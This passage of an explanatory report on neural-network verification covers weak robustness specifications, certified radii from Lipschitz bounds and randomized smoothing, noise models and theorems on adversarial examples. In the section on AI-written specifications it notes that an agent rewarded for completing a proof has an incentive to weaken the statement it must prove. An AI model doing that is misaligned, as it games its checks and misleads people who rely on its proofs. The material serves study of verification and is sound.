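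A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. The measure would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone who had it could label every new image correctly by taking one labelled example of each class and copying the label of the nearest one. The argument about stop signs therefore also applies to the choice of perturbation set.

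How often a specification forbids a correct change of answer depends on ε. MNIST is unusual because networks can resist large changes to its images. For colour photographs, the competition uses limits such as 1/255 and 8/255, which are probably too small to turn one object into another in most cases. Tramèr and colleagues do cite a case in which 16/255 was enough to make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. But specifications with such small limits don't cover many harmless changes. A stop sign photographed from a slightly different angle can differ from the original by far more than 8/255 at its edges, so a proof about the first photograph does not apply to the second.

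### Specifications that a useless model can meet

Demographic parity, one of the fairness properties that Seshia and colleagues list, requires the probability of each decision to be the same regardless of an applicant's sex, race or other sensitive attribute. For two groups A and B, a lender's model must satisfy P(approve | A) = P(approve | B). A model that approves everyone satisfies this, because both probabilities are 1. It is also monotone in income and perfectly robust, so a lender could prove all three properties of a model that ignores the application.

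Even a model that distinguishes between applicants can satisfy parity unfairly. It could approve 30% of each group, but choose the most creditworthy applicants in one and choose at random in the other.

A further specification could not easily rule out the first model. The lender would have to require the model to reject people who will not repay, but the lender trained the model to predict who those people are. An accuracy test is a more practical safeguard, though it needs a baseline, because if a fifth of past borrowers defaulted, a model that approves everyone is right 80% of the time.

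A specification is also empty if no input satisfies its input condition, because no network can then violate it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at the formal verification company Runtime Verification, give a mathematical example in *The proof is in the spec*. An AI program had to translate a deliberately false statement into Lean, a proof assistant: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The program declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement became provable.

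The same mistake is easy to make with networks, because the files that verifiers read describe a violation rather than the desired behaviour. If a mistyped bound makes the conditions contradict each other, the verifier correctly reports that no violation exists, which counts as a proof. A reviewer can detect this by asking the verifier to find any input that meets the input condition. No comparable check exposes the lender's model, because the parity specification has plenty of valid inputs.

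### Specifications in terms of what an image shows

Seshia and colleagues propose stating properties in terms of the scene instead of the pixels. Let s be a list of facts about a scene, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians, and let R be a procedure that turns s into an image. Their version of robustness requires the learned function f to give similar outputs f(R(s)) and f(R(s′)) whenever the scenes s and s′ are similar, however much the pixels differ.

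*CAMUS* uses a simulator as R. A designer who places a pedestrian in the simulated scene knows that the image contains one, so "if a pedestrian is within 20 metres, brake" becomes a precise statement. We can state the stop-sign property formally in the same way, but only for stop signs that the simulator can draw. If it never draws a sign covered in snow, a proof does not apply to such signs. Someone therefore has to measure how closely the simulator matches real roads, which the verifier cannot do.

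A competition benchmark on aircraft taxiing follows this approach with a learned R. One network generates a camera image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a second network steers from that image. The verifier treats the two as a single network with four inputs. Two are the distance and heading error, and the other two are internal settings of the image generator that vary the surroundings. These settings have no agreed meaning, so a reviewer cannot easily tell which weather or lighting conditions they cover.

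Detail can also be lost when a scene is translated into input for a verifier. The MetaRoom benchmark concerns a camera that moves slightly inside a room, by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre. To simplify the task, the benchmark represents the movement by the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes. The verifier lets every pixel vary independently within its range, which admits images that no camera movement could produce. A proof still covers the real movement, but a counterexample may be one of these impossible images.

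### Specifications learned from data

When nobody can write down which changes are harmless, researchers can train a network to produce them. In a benchmark from the developers of Marabou, another verifier, a generative network learned to shear (slant) images of digits. A digit's perturbation set is all the images the generator produces from it within a range of settings. Such a set is closer to real changes than a fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. But if some of the generated images no longer show the same digit, the specification has the fault that Tramèr and colleagues found.

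Another benchmark also uses a learned network to check the output. A generator produces an image of a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the image, and the property requires the estimate to be close to the request. A proof shows that the two networks agree, but it would still hold if both had the same error in distance.

The safeNLP benchmark derives its specifications from sentences. Marco Casadio and colleagues chose chatbot disclosure as one of its subjects because European law requires a chatbot to reveal that it isn't human when a user asks. They took sentences in which users ask whether they are talking to a human, changed characters and words, and had the language model Vicuna rephrase them. A separate language model then turned each version into the classifier's 30 inputs. The specification is the smallest 30-dimensional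 box that contains all versions of a sentence, and the classifier must recognise every point in it as the same question.

Nobody can inspect such a box directly, because it has 2³⁰ corners, about a billion, and most of it may correspond to no sentence at all. It may also contain sentences with a different meaning and leave out some ways of asking the question. A reviewer can read the rephrased sentences and check that they mean the same thing, but any further evidence that the box is right has to come from testing it on new sentences. Part of the assurance is therefore statistical, even when the verifier returns a proof.

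### More expressive specification languages

Some properties are easy to state in mathematics but hard to write in a form a verifier accepts. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard query language, allows only one network with one input and one output, so users cannot directly specify that two networks agree or that one network is monotone. Queries can also be so long that few reviewers would read them. Cordeiro and colleagues note that robustness around a single small image takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

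Researchers often got around these limits by changing the network. In the taxiing benchmark, the network has added connections that carry the inputs through to the output, because the property compares the two. Zhao and colleagues built the formulas for the power-grid constraints into their networks because the language has no sines or cosines.

VNN-LIB 2.0, which Roy and colleagues published in May 2026, removes several of these restrictions. A query can declare several networks, mark two of them as copies of the same one, and refer to values in hidden layers. To test the smoke alarm for monotonicity, a designer would declare N twice, with readings (a₁, a₂) for the first copy and (b₁, b₂) for the second, and ask for values that satisfy:

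- a₁ ≤ b₁ and a₂ ≤ b₂
- N(a₁, a₂) > N(b₁, b₂)

The readings (4.9, 0) and (4.9, 0.4) are a solution, so the property is false. A query can also declare two networks with the same structure but different weights, which is useful for checking that a compressed network still behaves like the original.

Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version in VNN-LIB 2.0. Four other benchmarks, including one on monotonicity in the ACAS Xu networks, exist only in that language. They were all in a secondary track, in which only six tools received a score. VNN-LIB 2.0 still has no trigonometric functions. It also has no way to describe how often inputs occur, so it cannot express demographic parity.

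The new version also has exact rules for what each query means. Roy and colleagues wrote them in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that they are consistent. A type checker rejects queries that mix different kinds of numbers or refer to an input the network doesn't have, but it would accept a query with a reversed inequality.

Two research languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, are designed to make specifications readable. In both, an engineer can define robustness once, in a few lines that resemble the mathematics, and apply it to a whole set of images. Vehicle also lets the engineer describe how real quantities become the network's inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues explain the need for this with the example of a yes-or-no question encoded as 1 or 0. Verifiers are usually given the whole range from 0 to 1 because it is easier to handle, so they also check meaningless values such as 0.97. A domain expert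 has a realistic chance of noticing a mistake in a specification that is short and written in familiar terms.

### Specifications written by AI

AI now writes many formal specifications of ordinary software, along with the proofs. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) observes that a computer can check the proofs, but people still have to check the definitions. Keles wants developers to name the properties they have proved instead of calling a whole program "formally verified". He also expects correctness to be harder to define for software closer to its users, just as a car seat is harder to specify than an engine.

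Tolmach and Klaus cite evidence that AI-written specifications often fail to capture what was intended. In one study, the computer accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's Lean translations of graduate-level mathematics as well-formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another study, on software, language models acting as reviewers missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. An agent rewarded for completing a proof also has an incentive to weaken the statement it must prove.

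*SpecGuard* (2026) examines where such translations fail. The system writes a Lean specification from the description of a software fault, translates the accompanying tests separately, and looks for conflicts between the two. It found the conflict in 1,301 of 2,094 runs on tasks that had one. In an audit of 99 wrong verdicts, 20% came from specifications that were incorrect or too narrow, while 69% came from the step that matches the specification to the tests. For one task, about encoding internet addresses, the specification was roughly 190 lines long and contained the general encoding algorithm, so a reviewer would have had to check a second program.

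## What does a certified robustness radius guarantee?

The verifiers described so far check local robustness for a distance ε that an engineer has chosen. Other methods calculate a certified radius for each input, and no change smaller than this radius can alter the answer. Most of these methods either limit how fast a network's scores can change or take the network's most common answer over many noisy copies of the input. Both approaches work on networks far too large for branch and bound.

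### Dividing the margin by the rate of change

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If the output is a score that has to change by m before the answer changes, the input has to change by at least m/L.

At the readings (4.5, 0.5), the smoke alarm's N is 4.543, which is 0.457 below the threshold. N rises fastest in the region where h₂ is zero, at a rate of √(1.0783² + 0.9511²) = 1.438 per unit of L2 distance. The certified radius is therefore 0.457/1.438 = 0.318. No smaller change in the readings can set off the alarm, which proves local robustness for the earlier ε of 0.3. The nearest readings that set it off are 0.385 away. The certified radius is smaller because the calculation assumes that N rises at its steepest rate all the way.

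Finding the constant 1.438 required the table of regions, which nobody can write out for a large network. A substitute that takes little computation is to multiply the constants of the separate layers. For the alarm, the first layer has a constant of 1.743, the ReLU 1 and the last layer 1.305. Their product is 2.275, which gives a radius of only 0.201, too small to prove robustness for ε = 0.3. The product equals the network's true constant only if every layer amplifies the same change as strongly as it can, which rarely happens. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the method by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), explains that the result is typically far too pessimistic.

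Researchers therefore build networks in which each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1. They usually use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length, so stacking such layers doesn't loosen the bound. Ordinary gradient steps would make the matrices non-orthogonal, and penalising departures from orthogonality keeps them only nearly orthogonal. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead trained networks with up to two billion parameters using an optimiser that moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

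With several labels, a change to the input can both lower the winning score and raise the runner-up's. The certified L2 radius is therefore the difference between the two scores divided by √2·L, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. If a 1-Lipschitz network scores "cat" at 0.7 and "dog" at 0.5, the radius is 0.2/√2, or about 0.141. The calculation needs only one run of the network, and Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, puts the time at milliseconds per input. However, rounding in the deployed network can make such a certificate false.

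This method does not apply to standard transformers, because their attention layers multiply the input by itself and so have no upper limit on their rate of change. Researchers have designed substitutes for attention that do have such a limit (Lipschitz attention), but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design for images.

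### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes no assumption about the network. It makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, runs the network on the noisy copies, and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible L2 radius for this vote.

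Suppose there are two labels, and the network gives label A to a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, with p_A above one half. If an attacker moves x by δ, the noisy copies also move by δ. The theorem applies to any network, so its guarantee must hold even for the one whose share of A labels falls the most.

Moving the cloud makes points on the side it leaves less likely and points on the side it approaches more likely. The worst network therefore gives label A to everything on the side the cloud leaves, up to a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Only the position along δ now matters, and in that direction the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a share p_A of the copies to fall on A's side, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) beyond x. After the move it is closer by ‖δ‖, and the share of votes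 for A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

For example, if σ is 0.5 and 90% of the copies receive label A, the radius is 0.64. p_A alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because the network with the flat boundary changes its answer just beyond R. With more than two labels and a runner-up share of p_B, the formula becomes R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

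### What sampling adds

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a real network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then count how many of 100,000 fresh copies receive it. From this count they calculate a lower limit on p_A at 99.9% confidence. They use this limit as p_A in the formula, and one minus the limit as the runner-up's share. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

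In the best case, all 100,000 copies receive the same label. The lower limit on p_A is then the probability at which 100,000 agreements in a row have a 0.1% chance. This is the same calculation as for the run of clean tests in the first section, and it gives p_A ≥ 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993 and a radius of 3.81σ. Even a network that gives every image the same label can't receive a larger radius from 100,000 copies. Ten times as many copies would raise the radius only to about 4.35σ.

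The 99.9% confidence level refers to the random draw of the noise. For any given input, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large, so 10,000 certificates may include about ten false ones. The 99.9% is not the probability that the label is right or that an attack will fail.

The certificate also applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise, which a deployed program can only approximate. Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Predicting from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of photographs, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker who stays within the radius cannot change the winner of the ideal vote, but can push the vote close enough to a tie that the program abstains.

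Small changes to the voting procedure can invalidate the formula. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, studied systems that discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure. In their simplest example, the input is a single number, σ is 1, and the label depends on whether the number is positive. The system keeps only copies below −1 or above 1. At −0.1, the negative label wins 57.6% of the remaining votes, so the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the label changes at zero, only 0.1 away. The formula fails because the share of discarded copies changes as the input moves. If the system counts discarded copies in the total, the two labels get 18.4% and 13.6% of the votes, and the general formula gives exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside the radii that the uncorrected formula gave for a publicly released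 filter.

### Covering small changes to every pixel

Many robustness specifications use L-infinity distance. If all 150,528 input values of an ImageNet photograph change by 8/255, the L2 distance is (8/255) × √150,528 = 12.2. Smoothing therefore needs a certified L2 radius of 12.2 to cover all such changes. The radius is at most 3.81σ, so σ must be at least 3.2.

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so this noise is more than three times as large as the difference between black and white. Someone who saw a single noisy value could tell a black pixel from a white one only 56% of the time. A network could average neighbouring pixels, but reducing the noise to 0.1 would take blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, leaving a picture seven blocks wide. In their main ImageNet results, Cohen and colleagues used noise of at most σ = 1, and at that level their classifier labelled only 44% of photographs correctly without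 any attack.

Conversely, an L2 radius of 1 on such a photograph guarantees little when every value changes. It covers shifts of up to 1/388 in each value, about two thirds of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

### Limits on other kinds of noise

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might give similar guarantees for other distances. In 2020, three groups proved limits on such guarantees for the L-infinity distance. Their theorems differ in which kinds of noise they cover and what they require of the classifier.

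Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, assume that the noise is independent for each of the d input values and has the same symmetric distribution, with mean zero, variance σ² and continuous support. If the top two labels have shares p₁ ≥ 1/2 and p₂, the largest L-infinity radius that holds for every classifier with those shares is at most

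(σ / (2√2 √d)) × (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).

The proof uses a classifier that adds up all d input values and compares the sum with a threshold. Raising every value by ε moves the sum by εd, but noise with standard deviation σ per value spreads the sum by only σ√d. A shift of roughly σ/√d per value can therefore change the answer. For shares of 99% and 1%, the upper limit on the radius is 7.1σ/√d, and Gaussian noise certifies a radius of 2.3σ/√d. No other noise of this kind can therefore certify a radius much more than three times as large. Noise spread evenly between −b and b does worse, with a radius below 2b/d.

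The theorem in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) covers any noise distribution, including one in which the noise on different pixels is related. The guarantee must hold for every base classifier, at every input where the top two shares differ by more than δ. The average squared noise per value must then be at least ε²d(1 − δ)/(800δ²), and for at least 99% of the values it must grow in proportion to d. For the ImageNet example with δ = 0.5, the typical noise per value must be at least 0.61, whereas Gaussian noise would need a σ of 18. The theorem establishes how the noise must grow with d, but at this image size its lower bound is far below what Gaussian noise requires.

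Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, even allow the noise distribution to change from one input to another. They impose two conditions:

- **Robustness:** if a label has a share of at least 1/2 + s at some input, it keeps at least half the votes at every input within distance ε, whatever the base classifier.
- **Accuracy:** for any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier has vote shares that differ by at least ℓ between them.

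If s/ℓ is below a fixed constant, the certified L-infinity radius ε is at most a constant divided by √d, where d is the dimension of the data. The limit on the L2 radius doesn't shrink as d grows.

Under L-infinity, the accuracy condition that Yang and colleagues call very mild also applies to two images that differ in a single pixel, which a classifier of photographs doesn't need to tell apart. Cohen and colleagues had pointed out that a photograph tolerates more noise at higher resolution, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. If σ can grow with √d, the L-infinity radius need not shrink. The theorems rule out a useful L-infinity radius from a fixed amount of noise as d grows, but they don't prove that smoothing must fail on every high-resolution image.

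The limits also assume that the certificate uses only the vote shares. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm that collects more statistics about the network but takes about 100 times as much computation. Another approach, double sampling, also draws copies from a second noise distribution. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), a review, identifies it as the only proposed solution that had a proof at the time. These limits don't apply to verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which prove L-infinity properties directly.

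### Certified training

The formulas give a useful radius only if the network keeps its answers well separated, which ordinary training does not encourage. A common defence, adversarial training, searches for a damaging change to each training image and trains the network on the altered image. The search can miss the worst change, so this method minimises a loss that may underestimate the true worst case, and it gives no guarantee. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, calculated for instance by interval bound propagation. This makes the network more robust and easier to verify.

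For 1-Lipschitz networks, one training loss falls to zero only when the correct class's score exceeds every other score by at least √2 ε. Hu and colleagues train for 1.5 times the radius they intend to certify. For smoothing, Cohen and colleagues train the base network on noisy images, since its training data would otherwise contain none. Later systems clean each noisy copy of the input with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, and pass the result to a classifier.

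σ has to be a compromise, because little noise permits only small radii and heavy noise lowers accuracy. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose σ separately for each input. The proof requires σ to stay constant throughout the certified radius, so they also smooth the network that chooses σ and report the smaller of the two networks' radii. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.75 by a fifth relative to earlier methods of the same kind, but prediction took about 60% more computation.

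### Current certified accuracies

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that a system labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The LipNeXt results are the highest that Hu and colleagues found for Lipschitz methods. The smoothing results come from Cohen and colleagues in 2019, and later methods have improved on them.

| Test set and method | L2 radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
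|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 0.14 (36/255) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 0.28 (72/255) | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 0.42 (108/255) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt trained for small radii | 0.14 (36/255) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt trained for large radii | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, smoothing with σ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| ImageNet, smoothing with σ = 0.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% |
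| ImageNet, smoothing with σ = 1 | 3 | 44% | 12% |

On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing certified more photographs in 2019 than LipNeXt does in 2026. But each smoothing certificate took 100,000 runs of the network and holds only with 99.9% confidence, while a LipNeXt certificate takes one run and is deterministic. LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 results depend on extra training images from a diffusion model. Without them, a smaller version reached 85.0% ordinary accuracy and 73.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.14.

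Accuracy under attack must lie between the two percentages in each row. For example, LipNeXt correctly classifies 92.7% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, and no attack within radius 0.14 can bring its accuracy below 81.7%. The exact figure depends on both the attack and the network.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certificates with the results of actual attacks on a network intrusion detector. The detector withstood 91.4% to 100% of the attacks, while its certified accuracy was 59.4% to 81.7%. Part of the gap arises because the certificates used only 200 noisy copies of each input. The attack results also count only inputs that the detector had originally labelled correctly. The attacks were designed against a different model, and stronger ones might have narrowed the gap.

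### Reading a certified accuracy of 60%

If a developer reports a certified accuracy of 60% at L2 radius 0.5 on 10,000 test images, a regulator can infer that the system labelled 6,000 of them correctly and that no change within that radius would alter those labels, except for the few false certificates that randomized smoothing allows. The guarantee includes attacks within the radius that nobody has invented yet, which testing against known attacks cannot rule out.

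The system mislabelled some of the other 4,000 images, and for the rest the method failed to certify a large enough radius, perhaps because its bound was loose. The regulator therefore cannot infer that these images are open to attack, and a low certified accuracy is weak evidence that a system is fragile.

The 60% applies to images in use only if they come from the same distribution as the test images. If they do, the certified share is between 59% and 61% with 95% confidence. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet photographs, which would give a range of 56% to 64%. The percentage is also an average, so an attacker who can choose which image to alter will look for one outside the certified 60%.

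A deployed system can also calculate a radius for each new image, and a regulator could require the system to refer decisions with a small radius to a person. This would catch unstable answers but miss wrong answers that have a large radius.

A report may list accuracies from different systems. Hu and colleagues trained one ImageNet network for radius 0.14 and another for radius 1, so no single network has both the 57.0% ordinary accuracy and the 22.4% certified accuracy in the table. A regulator should ask for the ordinary accuracy of the system the developer will deploy and its certified accuracy at several radii. If that system uses smoothing, the regulator should also ask for the noise level, the number of copies and the confidence.

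## What would a bound on noise in high-dimensional data require?

A certified radius of 0.5 helps only someone who knows that real disturbances stay below 0.5. Knowing this requires a noise model, which is a description of which disturbances are possible or probable and how large they are. Verifiers analyze only the network, so they cannot check whether the noise model is right about sensors, weather and attackers.

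### The contents of a noise model

A noise model for a single measurement can fit in one line. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof that a neural network keeps a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The proof assumes that the car's position sensor is never off by more than 0.25 units. A proof about a camera in rain would need a comparable assumption about noise in the images, and most of that assumption would be much harder to state.

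| What the model must state | Position sensor | Camera in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Distance or distribution | Absolute error of one number | No obvious choice, since drops blur, bend and brighten parts of the image |
| Size | 0.25 units | Up to the full range for some pixels, nothing for others |
| Correlation | Successive errors may depend on each other in any way | Neighbouring pixels change together, and a drop can stay for many frames |
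| Source | Anything, even an adversary who keeps within 0.25 | Nature, unless someone sprays the lens |
| Probability of staying inside | 100% | Depends on the weather where the camera operates |
| How long it remains true | As long as the car drives | Until the lens, the camera settings or the place of use changes |

The 100% is a strong assumption. Suppose the sensor's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that 0.25 is five standard deviations. At ten independent readings per second, the error exceeds 0.25 about once every two days. The proof covers unlimited driving time, so its premise would eventually fail. The designer would have to filter out implausible readings or repeat the proof with a wider bound.

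A camera image contains many more values that could exceed their bound. If each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph exceeded five standard deviations as rarely as the position sensor does, and independently of the others, about 8% of images would still have at least one value out of bounds. For such images to be as rare as the sensor's failures, the bound on each value would have to be 6.9 standard deviations.

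However, disturbances such as rain aren't independent from pixel to pixel. A list of how strongly each pair of values varies together would have 11.3 billion entries, and it would fully describe the noise only if the noise were Gaussian. An engineer therefore has to assume most of the correlations instead of measuring them.

### Long noise and nearby errors

Even independent noise is hard to describe with the usual perturbation sets. Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to every value in the photograph. The squared length of the noise is a sum of 150,528 terms that average 0.01, so its length is about √1,505, or 38.8. Variations among so many terms nearly cancel, so almost every sample has a length between 38.6 and 39.0.

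An L2 set that contains this noise needs a radius of 39. A set that large also contains images in which a patch of 22 by 22 pixels has changed from black to white, which is enough to replace a distant road sign. An L-infinity set would need an ε of about 0.69, and at 0.5 it already includes the uniform grey image. No useful classifier could give the same answer for every image in either set. A model of random noise therefore has to be probabilistic, and the property to verify is that the network errs on at most a certain share of noisy inputs.

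That property gives little protection against deliberate changes. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply a classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, to the noisy copies of an image. If a network misclassifies a share μ of these copies, with μ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most

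−σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is again the distribution function of a standard normal variable. For one error in a million, this is 4.75σ, or about 0.48. At least half of the noisy images therefore lie within 0.48 of an error, although the noise itself is 39 long. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 0.48 moves each value by less than a third of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

The theorem holds for errors of any shape. Errors are furthest from the noisy copies when they all lie beyond a flat boundary. If only one noisy copy in a million falls beyond that boundary, it lies 4.75σ from the original image. The noise is spread over 150,528 directions, so it typically moves a copy only about σ towards the boundary or away from it. The half of the copies that move towards it are all within 4.75σ of an error. Any other arrangement with the same error rate brings errors at least as close to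 half of the copies.

Ford and colleagues assume an error rate of 1% under noise with σ = 0.1 and a flat boundary, which puts the nearest error 0.23 from the original image. If the input has three values, a typical noise sample has length 0.17, which is less than that distance. But if the input is a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, the typical length is 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the error.

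Networks come close to this limit in practice. For five image classifiers, Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and searched for the nearest error to each copy. The median distances were near the theoretical maximum for the observed error rates. The error rates in noise were therefore enough to explain the nearby errors, without any peculiar weakness in the networks.

The error rate would have to fall below Φ(−10), or about 10⁻²³, for the median distance to the nearest error to exceed 1 at σ = 0.1. No test could measure a rate that low. A noise model therefore has to distinguish natural noise from changes chosen by an adversary. A network can be correct under nearly all random noise of length 39 and still fail under a chosen change about 80 times shorter.

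### Theorems that limit every classifier

The dimension barriers for randomized smoothing apply to one way of certifying robustness, but three papers from 2018 derive limits for all classifiers. They rely on concentration of measure, the fact that under many high-dimensional distributions, any region with a substantial share of the probability lies close to almost every point. The papers make different assumptions about the data and the classifier.

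Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, study points spread uniformly over two concentric spheres in n dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A classifier must identify which sphere a point is on. If it misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. For a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, this bound is about 0.10.

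A ReLU network trained on 50 million points from two concentric spheres made no errors on 20 million test points. But a search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network shows how both results can hold. It computes a weighted sum of the squares of the coordinates in 500 perpendicular directions and compares the sum with 1. It makes no errors exactly when every weight lies between 0.59 and 1. For a typical point on the inner sphere, each square is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average weight, and weights that are too high offset weights that are too low. After training on a million points, the network had more than 300 weights outside the correct range, but its estimated error rate was far below one in a billion. An attacker could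 still cause an error by moving a point towards a direction with a wrong weight. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the network on 50 million points, all 500 weights fell within the range, so it made no errors. The limit therefore applies only when some errors remain.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, keep that premise but allow any distribution with concentration of measure. Their proof enlarges the set of errors until it covers half of the probability, and then nearly all of it. If the n inputs are independent, an attacker needs to change only on the order of √n of them. For 150,528 inputs, √n is about 388. But neighbouring pixels of a photograph are far from independent, and the paper leaves open whether real images have the kind of distribution its theorem requires.

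In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) do without the premise of errors. For images with values between 0 and 1, they assume that:

- the classifier gives every possible image a label;
- the class in question receives at most half of all possible images;
- the probability density of the class is nowhere more than U times that of uniformly random pixels.

A random image of the class is then misclassified, or lies within L2 distance ε of an image with a different label, with probability at least

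1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

If U is 1, this is 99.97% at ε = 1, whatever the number of pixels. But U equals 1 only for a class that looks like random static. If a class is spread uniformly over half of each pixel's range, U is 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 129, a third of the distance from an all-black to an all-white image. Whether the theorem guarantees anything useful for photographs therefore depends on the third premise.

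The other two matter less. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not cover a classifier that may answer "don't know", but they point out that an attacker can still push images into the "don't know" region. The theorem also counts a change of label within ε as a failure even when the new label is correct, as with the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues. Mahloujifar and colleagues count only changes that make the classifier wrong.

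### Data that occupy a small region

Shafahi and colleagues themselves doubt that dimension is the cause. They imagine enlarging the handwritten digits of MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels. This multiplies the dimension by b² and all L2 distances by b. An attacker then needs a change b times as long, but each pixel changes by the same amount as before, so the best possible robustness is effectively the same. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photographs were far easier to attack, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which spreads each class over more of the space.

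Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove this in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* for inputs scaled to fit inside a ball of radius 1. If some classifier has an error rate of at most δ under all L2 changes up to ε, then at least one class must have 1 − δ of its probability inside a set whose volume is at most C·exp(−nε), where n is the input dimension and C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

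A point is safe from an attack of size ε only if it lies more than ε inside the edge of its class's region. In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is close to its edge. Removing an outer layer of thickness 0.02 from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves 0.98³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻²⁷, of the volume. A robust classifier can therefore exist only if the data lie in a tiny fraction of the space.

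Researchers also call this property concentration, although it is nearly the opposite of the concentration of measure in the earlier theorems. Those theorems require probability to be spread widely enough that every large region is near everything else, whereas Pal and colleagues require it to be packed into a tiny volume.

A tiny volume isn't enough, because two classes could share the same one. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class also keeps nearly all of its probability at least 2ε away from the other classes' small sets. In one of their examples, the first class surrounds a point on a sphere, with distances from that point spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The second class covers the rest of the sphere uniformly. A flat boundary between them leaves only 10% of the first class exposed to changes of 0.01, and in high dimensions almost none of the second.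 The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues doesn't limit robustness here, because the density of the first class has no upper bound.

Both sets of theorems are correct, so the dispute is about how natural images are distributed. Pal and colleagues infer that these images probably occupy a tiny volume, since people recognise them robustly and certified defences achieve some success. However, this isn't a direct measurement of the data, and it doesn't provide a method for finding the robust classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, likewise concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples. The theorems give a regulator no reason to reject a robustness claim about images outright, but they show that any such claim depends on how the images are distributed as well as on the noise.

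### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

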